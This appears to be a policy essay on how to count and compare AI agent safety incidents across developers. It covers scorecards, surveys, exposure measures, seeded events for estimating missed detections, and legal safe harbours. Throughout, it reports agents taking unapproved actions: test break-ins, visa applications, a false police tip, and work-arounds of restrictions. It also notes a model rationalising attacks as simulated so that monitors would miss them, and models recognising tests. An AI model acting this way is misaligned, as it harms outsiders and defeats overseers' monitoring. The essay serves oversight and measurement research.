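*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. Companies can earn one point on each of 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers.

The 2025 edition, published in December, covers 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89% of cases. The companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

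Even finding what a company has published is difficult. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also searched with an AI agent, which found relevant information they had missed for an average of 13 of the 100 indicators.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek were in a middle group with scores between 26 and 46. DeepSeek later failed the AI Safety Index.

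Three of the indicators come close to counting safety-related events. They cover whether a company discloses major security incidents, cases of misuse, and statistics on how often it enforces its rules for users. But a company earns the point for disclosing the numbers, whatever they are, so one that discloses 10,000 cases of misuse gets the same point as one that discloses ten.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which the researchers interpret as a decline in transparency. Some of the decline is real. For instance, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also added companies that had never taken part. With this many changes, comparing the two averages doesn't give a reliable trend.

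### High scores and safety failures

The break-ins by AI agents allow a rough test of whether companies with high scores have fewer failures. The AI Safety Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the public learned of the break-ins from July onwards, so they couldn't have influenced the grades. The four companies that disclosed break-ins were the top four in the Index. If disclosures were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

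This doesn't mean the top four have worse safeguards. They probably run more agents on difficult tasks, and they may look harder for incidents and be more willing to admit them. The Index mentions an Alibaba agent that acted without permission, so the lower-ranked companies have problems too. Without incident rates for each company, we can't tell whose safeguards fail most often.

A scorecard also can't include failures that the company hasn't noticed. The experts graded Anthropic without knowing about its January break-in, which the company didn't discover until August.

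The Index compares companies' whistleblowing policies with their conduct, and the two often differ. Meta had a reasonable written policy but enforced an agreement that forbade criticism of the company. The experts also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

Low grades may be more informative. xAI failed in governance and in Current Harms, where experts cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But the experts graded both domains from evidence the institute had compiled, so their grades aren't an independent test. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

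### Did the companies change?

The Future of Life Institute wants its Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The best evidence that scorecards can influence companies comes from the Transparency Index. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies wrote reports that disclosed new information on an average of about 16 indicators each, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). The average score rose from 37 to 58 within seven months. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes for preparing the reports.

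This was a change in disclosure, though, and it didn't last. Only seven companies wrote reports for the 2025 edition. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

The group of companies answering the AI Safety Index's survey has also changed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

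There is less sign that the rankings improved safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary safety system is eroding. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of the framework that SaferAI had scored at 34%. One of the Index's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

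Of the eight companies that the Index graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, four got a lower grade the second time and only Meta got a higher one. We can't tell from the grades whether the companies would have retreated further without the scorecards, though they might have.

### Scorecards compared with an anonymous survey

Among the six invented developers in the Frontier Model Forum example, F had the worst record, with 2.0 control incidents per million agent tasks, and D had the best, with 0.6. If F published a detailed safety framework and answered every questionnaire while D published nothing, a scorecard would probably rank F well above D despite F's higher incident rate.

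An anonymous survey would give the public only the industry rate of 1.25, or at most coded results like those in Norway's risk level project. The scorecard would mislead a customer choosing between D and F, and the survey would not help them choose.

The survey would be much better at showing a trend. If all six developers halved their incidents while their agents did the same amount of work, the industry rate would fall to about 0.63. The scorecards might not change, because no company would have published a new policy.

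A survey depends on companies agreeing to take part, unless a government requires it, but a scorecard can grade companies without their cooperation. The Future of Life Institute graded Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI even though none of them answered its questions. Stelling and colleagues, however, left out companies without a framework, including Mistral and Z.ai, which had promised one in Seoul. Cohere, which kept its promise, came last because these companies were not ranked.

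Scorecards can also record things that incident counts leave out, such as the retreat from the promises to pause, which wouldn't show up in a count of control incidents, at least until something went wrong. Publishing results by company, rather than as an industry average, also makes it easier to press a particular company for an explanation. A journalist can ask Meta why it got a D+, or a board member can ask why the company has no internal audit when a competitor does.

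The two methods could support each other. The AI Safety Index already gives developers credit for answering its own survey. It could also give credit to those that submit their incident counts to an anonymous survey every year and let an auditor check them against internal records. Developers could then improve their public scores by taking part, without publishing their counts. The collector would need permission to disclose which developers had submitted counts. SafeOCS doesn't have this permission, but a Forum survey could get it from the Forum's members. The credit should depend only on submitting the counts and having them checked, not on how low they are. Otherwise, the pressure to look good in the ranking would also affect what developers report to the survey.

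## Making counts from different AI developers comparable

An anonymous survey can show a trend only if developers count in the same way. Public counts of AI incidents follow no agreed method, and papers draw different conclusions from them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these figures severe underestimates and interprets the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than they can check its safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of use and finds that use is growing much faster, so by that measure the number of incidents per use is falling.

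Both could be right, since a total can rise while the rate falls. But the counts behind them are weak. The insurance study acknowledges that its incident index is very noisy because it adds together actual harms, attempts at misuse that companies stopped, and allegations in lawsuits. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives no exposure measure. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that each incident database has its own procedures for verifying and classifying cases.

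A survey designer would need rules for what counts as one event, which period it belongs to, what to divide the count by, and how to allow for events that nobody noticed.

### What counts as one event

A State Department official said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The department processed none of the 20, which could enter a survey in at least three ways:

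| Rule | Events | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Count every form | 20 | One faulty test can produce hundreds of events |
| Count every separate period of activity | 2 | Somebody has to decide how long a gap starts a new event |
| Count every cause | 1 | A failure that keeps recurring looks like a single mistake |

If another developer had five incidents of this kind, Anthropic would have either four times as many or a fifth as many.

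Counts of causes are hard to compare because each company decides how broadly to define a cause, even though causes are what engineers fix. Anthropic sorted the cases it disclosed in October into four types of behaviour, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the company described most of them as forms of "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. A developer that counted by cause could therefore count all the incidents in a report as four events, or as little more than one.

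Other disclosures have the same problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's figures from July: three incidents in six test runs, with four of the runs affecting the same organisation. Anderson writes that OpenAI disclosed "six reports" of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, but a report can cover one event or many. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs of its July test. Its *Incident Report* says these "were not separate incidents" but clustered into a few connected behaviours. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists all 19 as one incident.

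A survey could instead count **episodes**. An episode would be all the unapproved actions by one model, in one test or product, against one organisation, with no more than 30 days between one action and the next. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but every developer would use the same one, and they wouldn't have to agree on what caused the actions. The visa applications would count as two episodes, and Anthropic's July cases as three. AISI's test would count as at least two, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted in separate runs. Developers would also report the number of runs and actions in each episode, so that readers could distinguish an episode involving one form from an episode involving 19.

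The designer also has to decide which actions count as events. In July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted an invented tip. A spam filter caught it, and no detective saw it. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

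METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases and includes a case only if the agent clearly acted against the user's intention. Someone applying this criterion strictly could exclude the false tip, because no instruction prohibited it.

API's rule that a spill counts once petrol leaves the tank is easier to apply. An AI survey could similarly count an event once an agent submits, changes or takes something on an outside system without its operator's prior approval. The false tip would then count, regardless of what the instructions left out or what the spam filter did afterwards.

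This rule would also include many trivial events, so the survey would need a measure of severity. Norway weights its precursor events by expected deaths, but nobody could estimate that number for an event involving a visa form. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to hide this). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. Scores like these could distinguish trivial events from attacks without an estimate of harm.

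### Which period an event belongs to

The model submitted the Philadelphia tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October.

The table gives the same dates for four episodes involving Anthropic's models. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the January break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out during a test.

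| Episode | Occurred | Found | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a test | January (Q1) | August (Q3) | September (Q3) |
| One visa application | May (Q2) | Late September (Q3) | 8 October (Q4) |
| False tip to police | 18 July (Q3) | 28 September (Q3) | 7 October (Q4) |
| 19 visa applications | August (Q3) | Late September (Q3) | 8 October (Q4) |

The quarterly totals depend entirely on the choice of date:

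| Date used | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Detection | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Notice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A chart of the four episodes by date of detection would show a sudden spike in the third quarter, although two of them happened earlier. Charting by date of notice would put three of them in a quarter when none occurred.

Press accounts give different years for the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the 20 applications to August 2025, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. TVN24 gives the months without a year, which suggests 2026. If PJ Media is right, those 19 belong in the previous year's count. A collector should take the date from the developer's logs.

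For a trend in safety, the date of occurrence is the right one, because it shows when the safeguards failed. The collector can allow for late discoveries by comparing counts of the same age. Suppose developers report 30 episodes for 2026 by the end of March 2027, and later searches raise the total to 45 by March 2028. Their first count for 2027, also due in March 2028, is 36. Comparing 36 with 45 suggests that episodes fell by 20%. Comparing 36 with 30, the first count for the earlier year, shows a rise of 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

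A comparison of first counts is fair only if developers search equally hard each year. A deadline of 31 March gives them three months to find even the last events of December. That would have been enough for the Philadelphia tip but not for the January break-in, which took about seven months to come to light.

The dates of detection and notice are still worth collecting because they show how quickly a developer notices a failure and warns the people affected. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July. Its security team noticed on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

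### What to divide by

An agent's log can supply several exposure measures. AISI analyses transcripts that typically contain the task instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results. A **tool call** is an agent's request to use software, for example to open a web page or run a command. Companies also count tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes.

| Exposure measure | What distorts it |
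|---|---|
| Agent runs | A run may last two minutes or more than a day |
| Agent-hours | Faster hardware fits more actions into an hour, and time spent waiting counts as activity |
| Tool calls | One call may read a single file, while another starts a script that performs a hundred actions |
| Tokens | A model that reasons at length uses more tokens for the same actions |
| Staff hours | A developer can run many more agents without hiring anyone |

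These distortions can reverse a ranking. Suppose developers X and Y each have ten episodes in a year. X's agents complete 1 million runs of six minutes each, or 100,000 agent-hours in total. Y's agents complete 100,000 runs of four hours each, or 400,000 agent-hours. Y has 100 episodes per million runs and X has 10, so Y's rate is ten times X's. If the rate is calculated per 100,000 agent-hours instead, Y has 2.5 episodes and X has 10, so Y's rate is a quarter of X's.

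Staff hours would be a poor denominator for AI developers, though they are acceptable for refineries, where people run the equipment. If a developer's agents made ten times as many tool calls and had five times as many episodes while the number of employees stayed the same, the rate per staff hour would rise fivefold, but the rate per tool call would halve.

The best of these measures is probably the number of tool calls that can change something outside the developer's systems, such as by submitting a form, sending a message or uploading code. Each such call is an opportunity for the kind of event that the survey counts. Developers would still have to agree on how to count a script that sends a hundred messages.

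Without that restriction, a developer could lower its rate just by including harmless activity. Anthropic's first rate, one break-in per 47,000 runs, came only from cybersecurity tests that the company believed had involved internet access. The company later searched 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Dividing the four break-ins known by September by 481 million gives one in 120 million. This is about 2,500 times lower than the first rate, but most of the added transcripts probably came from work in which a break-in was much less likely.

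### One test, many rates

Even within a single dataset, a count depends heavily on the unit used. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the 122 runs in AISI's July test contained more than 212,000 messages.

| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 incident, as the AI Incident Database counts | 122 runs | 0.8 per 100 runs |
| 10 runs with an unsanctioned action | 122 runs | 8.2 per 100 runs |
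| 19 unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 15.6 per 100 runs |
| 19 unsanctioned actions | 212,000 messages | 0.09 per 1,000 messages |

The runs were also unusually long. After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 older transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Those transcripts averaged about 100 messages, compared with more than 1,700 per run in the July test. The most serious attack lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). If AISI divided its incidents by the number of runs, one of these long runs would count the same as a short one from an earlier test, although it gave the agent far more opportunities to misbehave.

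The overall rate also depends on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. At these rates, all 122 runs would have included about 25 with unsanctioned actions if AISI had used only Mythos 5, and three or four if it had used only GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. If they had been, a gap this large would have occurred by chance only about 2% of the time. But one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. The 19 actions came mainly from a single agent's sustained line of activity, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are much weaker evidence than nine unconnected failures would be.

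None of these rates shows how often agents behave this way in normal use. AISI disabled safeguards, allowed internet access and did not tell its agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. The task was a hacking challenge, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that such tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles.

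A collector can't correct for this by dividing the test rate by a fixed number, because nobody knows how much each of these conditions contributed. For example, some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt was not the whole cause. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

Tests with reduced safeguards should have their own line in the survey, with their own exposure. Otherwise, a developer that doubled its number of difficult tests would look more dangerous even if its products had not changed. Within that line, the most useful comparison would be between successive models given the same test under the same conditions.

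### Correcting for events that nobody noticed

A developer can report only the events it finds. Consider two invented companies whose agents do the same amount of work:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Events reported | 80 | 40 |

If developer A has 100 events and detects 80% of them, it reports 80. If developer B has 200 events but detects only 20%, it reports 40, half as many as A despite having twice as many events. If B then improved its monitoring to detect 80%, its reported count would rise from 40 to 160, and it would seem to have become four times as dangerous.

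The survey could estimate the share detected by planting **seeded events**, which are staged examples of forbidden actions. An outside party could write realistic logs of an agent using a stolen password, for instance, and insert them among the real logs without telling the people who monitor them. No agent would do anything on a real system. The collector then calculates:

estimated events = events detected × (seeded events planted ÷ seeded events caught)

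Suppose the outside party seeds 50 events at each company, and A catches 40 while B catches 10. The estimate for A is 80 × (50 ÷ 40) = 100, and for B it is 40 × (50 ÷ 10) = 200, which restores the correct order.

Fifty seeded events are barely enough, though. Catching 10 of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 11% to 33%, so B's real total could be between roughly 120 and 360. A's could be between 90 and 120. If B caught 40 of 200 seeded events instead, its range would narrow to about 150 to 270.

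More seeded events would not help if they were easier to catch than real ones. If B caught 30 of the 50 seeded events but still only 20% of the real ones, its estimated total would be 40 × (50 ÷ 30), or about 67. The corrected figures would again make B look safer than A.

Scripted examples may well be too easy. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to the July incident, found that the model often justified its attacks by claiming, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also cites Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have failed to flag the model's actions because the model's reasoning made them seem acceptable. A seeded event in which the agent plainly states that it is stealing a password would not test this weakness.

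The testers could replace the script with a real model in a simulated environment, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

Seeded events also measure detection only in the logs where testers plant them. If testers had planted them only among the runs in Anthropic's first scan, the company could have caught every one and still missed the January break-in, which was in a different batch. Testers should plant seeded events at random wherever agents create logs, before anyone selects which logs to search.

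The seeded events also have to resemble every kind of event the survey counts. Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as its break-ins, then widened its search to less serious ones, according to a statement that PJ Media quotes. A high score on staged break-ins would not have measured how well it could notice visa forms.

Another way to estimate the total number of events is to compare two independent searches of the same logs. Suppose B finds its 40 events, an outside reviewer finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The reviewer found a quarter of B's events, so the reviewer's 50 are probably about a quarter of all events, which gives a total of about 200. The estimate will be too low if some events are so well hidden that both searches miss them.

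Such a search requires much more access than surveys normally have, but there is a precedent. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. A yearly survey could use a smaller random sample.

Because all these estimates are rough, the collector should publish the number of events found, the estimated share detected and the corrected total together. Readers could then see whether a rise in the number found came from more events or from better monitoring.

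### An illustrative set of indicators

The following illustrative set of indicators applies these rules, but no developer or official body has adopted it. Indicators 1 to 3 are lagging and 4 to 6 are leading. "Outside calls" are tool calls that can change something outside the developer's systems.

| Indicator | Count | Exposure measure | Exclusions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside incidents | Episodes in which an agent takes an unapproved action on an outside system | Millions of outside calls | Actions that an attacker caused and tests with reduced safeguards, both listed separately | An auditor reclassifies a random sample and looks for complaints from outsiders |
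| 2. Precursor events | Episodes in which an agent reaches the internet from a closed environment, uses a password nobody gave it, or alters its monitoring | Millions of tool calls of all kinds | Tests designed to provoke these actions, listed separately | An auditor compares the count with network and access records that agents can't edit |
| 3. Days to notice | Median days from detection to telling the organisation affected | None needed | Episodes that affected no outsider | An auditor checks the dates of the first alert and the notice |
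| 4. Missed seeded events | Seeded events that monitoring did not catch | All seeded events planted | None, so a seeded event lost from the logs counts as missed | An outside party writes and plants the events |
| 5. Unsearched activity | Outside calls that neither software nor staff examined | All outside calls | Activity on customers' systems that the developer can't see, listed separately | An auditor compares the logs with network traffic |
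| 6. Overdue repairs | Safety fixes that missed their deadline | All safety fixes due that year | Fixes that a stronger safeguard made unnecessary | An auditor inspects a sample of finished fixes |

The number of days a developer takes to notice an event is the only measure that could be compared between developers now, because it requires just two dates and no estimate of exposure. For the Philadelphia tip, it is nine days. The count should start from the first alert about the event, whether software or a person raised it. Otherwise a developer could improve its figure by leaving alerts unread.

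The set doesn't compare developers on the time from an incident's occurrence to its detection, because a developer that searches its old transcripts will find old incidents that lengthen its average delay. For example, Anthropic would have had a shorter average delay if it had never found the January break-in.

Counts of outside incidents and precursor events could at first be combined into industry totals, while each developer tracks its own trend. Comparing developers would require a trial year with worked examples, a shared definition of an outside call, and at least a rough estimate of the share of events each developer detects. Even then, a single developer's count may be too small to tell whether good safeguards or luck explain it.

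Amounts of unsearched activity could probably be compared across developers once they agree on what counts as examining a call. A keyword search is less thorough than having a second model read the whole transcript.

For now, counts of missed seeded events and overdue repairs are useful only within one company. Seeded events have to fit a company's own tools and logs, so a developer whose events were easier to detect would look better. Counts of missed events could become comparable if the same outside party tested every developer with events of similar difficulty. Each developer also sets its own repair deadlines, so one that allowed a year for every fix would rarely have overdue repairs.

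Existing proposals contain parts of this set, though often for other purposes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that developers build indicators in a standard format so they can later share them with regulators, individually or as totals. It focuses mainly on what AI can do and how much AI research it automates, so it offers a model for the format but not for the events to count.

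Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. One measure, which covers "AI subversion incidents", is close in purpose to the precursor events above. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals, and consider subversion incidents a promising candidate for such reporting. They expect tracking these incidents to take somewhat more effort than keeping lists of what AI systems have permission to do. Developers might start with such lists, which could also help them identify the tool calls that belong in the exposure measure.

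*Safe-SDL* (2026) has the most similar set of indicators, designed for laboratories in which AI plans and runs the experiments. It includes incidents per operating hour by severity, the time from detecting a hazard to taking protective action, and how complete the logs are. Operating hours may suit these laboratories better than they suit AI developers, because a chemical reaction takes the same time however fast the model is.

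*Safe-SDL* also measures the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags as unsafe, a measure that the illustrative set leaves out. Developers should report this share alongside indicator 4, because a monitor that flagged every action would catch all the seeded events but be useless to the staff who review its alerts.

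## What developers would leave out, and why

Audits and seeded events can uncover much of what a developer leaves out of its return, but a well-designed survey would also remove some of the reasons for leaving things out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". Developers also have secrets to protect, even where nobody would sue or fine them. Each of these pressures needs its own remedy, because a promise of secrecy gives little protection against a court order, and immunity from lawsuits wouldn't stop a company from underreporting to show a lower number than its rival.

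CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that an American developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. A duty usually arises only if the incident also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a sector-specific rule. Most of the precursor events that a survey would cover meet none of these conditions, so developers would often be free to leave them out.

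### Confidentiality

A developer might write in a report, "In the third week of training, a model that we are teaching to run week-long research projects found a flaw in our access gateway and used it to reach the internet." Competitors would learn what the company is building and how far along it is, and attackers would learn that the gateway has a flaw. If the developer removed these details, readers would learn only that one precursor event occurred.

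Confidentiality therefore mostly makes reports less detailed, and may not reduce their number. The public record of 2026 fits this, since companies named the exact model and version in only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger. But fear of liability would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from this figure which pressure was stronger.

Some of the indicators suggested earlier survive as bare numbers, while others become useless.

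| Indicator | Value as a bare number | What the missing details would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Days to notice | Keeps its full meaning | Nothing sensitive |
| Outside incidents | Useful with a severity grade | How the agent got in |
| Precursor events | Useful if divided into a few fixed types | Which safeguards an unreleased model can get past |
| Unsearched activity | Useful as an industry average | Where a developer's monitoring is thin |
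| Missed seeded events | Weak, because the share missed depends on how hard the events were to spot | Which tricks the monitoring doesn't catch |
| Overdue repairs | Very weak, because ten trivial repairs look worse than one open door | Which flaws are still open |
| Accounts of causes | None | Capabilities, security gaps and research plans |

The best remedy is to separate the numbers from the accounts and publish the accounts later. Delayed publication already works in software security. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI collector could hold back the description of a security gap until the developer has closed it, and the description of a model until the model is released. A fixed limit on the delay, perhaps a year, would prevent a developer from blocking publication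 forever by never releasing the model.

Developers could also use secrecy as an excuse to leave things out. Someone outside the company, such as an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, should therefore see the full account and decide whether each deletion protects a real secret.

### Liability

Plaintiffs can use a candid report to show when a developer knew about a danger. If a developer reports in March that its agents can switch off their own monitoring, and in June an agent does this and damages a hospital's records, the March report shows that the company had known about the danger for three months. The hospital's lawyers could then argue that the company was reckless, which can increase the damages awarded.

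The legal risk to developers is real in 2026. Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission was moving ahead with its investigation, although it was unclear how extensive it would be under an administration that prefers light regulation. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which, according to CNA, could include concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. In either case, the developer's own incident records would be obvious evidence.

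Even a count can be used as evidence against a developer. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege in their complaint that the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The parents could use the number of flags to argue that the company had been warned.

The best evidence of how liability changes reporting comes from investigations of data breaches. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on how hackers had stolen its customers' data. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who could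 read the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. The study can't show how common this is, but an AI developer would have the same reasons to do it. The developer could report an accurate count of incidents while nobody, including its own engineers, got a proper explanation of what went wrong.

### How aviation and health care protect reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules for US aviation and punishes pilots who break them. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, so NASA took over collecting confidential reports in 1976. In US health care, a 2005 law created a legal category called **patient safety work product**, which protects reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for an approved patient safety organisation.

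| | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Patient safety work product |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Hospitals and other care providers |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which can't punish anyone | A patient safety organisation that the health department has listed |
| What the law shields | The FAA can't use the report for enforcement and waives penalties for many inadvertent violations | Courts can't normally order the release of the report or admit it as evidence |
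| What stays open | Radar data, recordings and witnesses, as well as reports of crimes and accidents | Medical records, bills and witnesses |
| Evidence on reporting | About 100,000 reports a year | No clear measurement of the law's effect |

NASA removes the name from a report and sends the identification slip back to the reporter. TinyFish notes that NASA doesn't keep a copy. If the FAA later discovers the same mistake through radar, the pilot can use the slip to prove they reported it within 10 days. The FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension. This protection doesn't apply to a pilot who broke the rules deliberately, committed a crime, had an accident or has a recent violation on record.

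TinyFish compares this with SAFE, an alliance's reporting scheme. SAFE has defined what evidence it wants, but companies may have little reason to submit it, because reports go to the alliance instead of an independent body, the plan to remove identities isn't yet in place, and companies that disclose get no formal protection.

The number of reports NASA receives shows that people use its reporting system, but not what share of mistakes they report. NASA warns against using these counts to estimate how often something happens, so the system can provide lessons but not indicators.

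In 2001, Denmark promised air traffic controllers and pilots confidentiality and freedom from punishment for incidents they reported promptly. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, published in 2004 by an international aviation working group, states that the Danish air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before. More dangerous skies can't explain an increase that large. But the new system also made it an offence not to report, so we can't credit the whole increase to the protection.

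Courts have limited such protection in health care. In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the federal law to withhold an incident report that state rules required it to make. Florida's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The same problem would arise for AI if Congress protected voluntary reports while California and New York required reports on the same events. A developer's lawyers would then have to determine which law each document was written for.

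The 2005 law doesn't seem to have solved underreporting either. The health department's inspector general had doctors review the records of Medicare patients hospitalized in October 2008, shortly before the detailed rules took effect. The hospitals' own incident systems had missed 86% of the cases of harm the doctors found. A similar review of patients from October 2018 found that hospitals had missed about half. Legal protection might explain the improvement, but so might better record systems.

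When staff in the earlier review didn't report an event, it was usually because they hadn't recognised it as something they should report. Immunity can't fix that, so AI developers will need clear examples of what to report as well as protection.

### A safe harbour for AI incidents

A **safe harbour** is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the reporter in certain ways. GovAI recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, and would also require developers to fix the failures they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework.

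The main objection to a safe harbour is that a company could use it to hide wrongdoing. In the early 1990s, the US Coast Guard tried to set up a near-miss programme like NASA's. According to Maritime Reporter (2018), the Justice Department objected so strongly that the effort ended. The department argued that the government should not limit its use of information it already had about possible wrongdoing. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which assesses a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop behind the framework's other obligations.

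Such abuse has happened in aviation. The FAA runs a separate programme that spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and fix it at once. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep flying, and they made about 1,450 more flights before Southwest had inspected them all. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million to settle. The programme had protected Southwest even though the airline hadn't met the main condition of stopping the violation.

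Supporters of a safe harbour may reply that the law can protect the report without protecting the facts in it, as the US health care law and CIPSEA both do. If a developer turned off its monitoring to save money and an agent then broke into a bank, the bank's lawyers could still demand the log entry showing when the monitoring was turned off, and question the engineers under oath.

This reply is sound in principle but weaker for AI than for hospitals. A patient knows she was in hospital and her medical record is a manageable size, whereas a company may not know that an agent was ever in its systems. Anthropic alone had 481 million transcripts to search. Without the report, a victim may never find the ten relevant transcripts, even with a legal right to them. The protection should therefore not extend to a short notice telling the victim the date, the systems affected and what the agent did.

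With that addition, a workable safe harbour for AI might have these terms:

- Neither regulators nor private plaintiffs can use the report or the analysis written for it as evidence.
- Transcripts, logs, emails and testimony stay available to courts, and the developer has to preserve them.
- The developer still has to pay for any harm its agents caused.
- The protection lapses if the developer reports late, lies, or leaves a known danger in place.
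- An independent body, not the developer or the regulator, decides whether the developer has met the conditions.

The leniency the White House task force recommended in November is much narrower. Shorouk News reports that officials thought current enforcement standards might be outdated, and that the leniency could last longer than the initial 12 months. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position but not one in OpenAI's.

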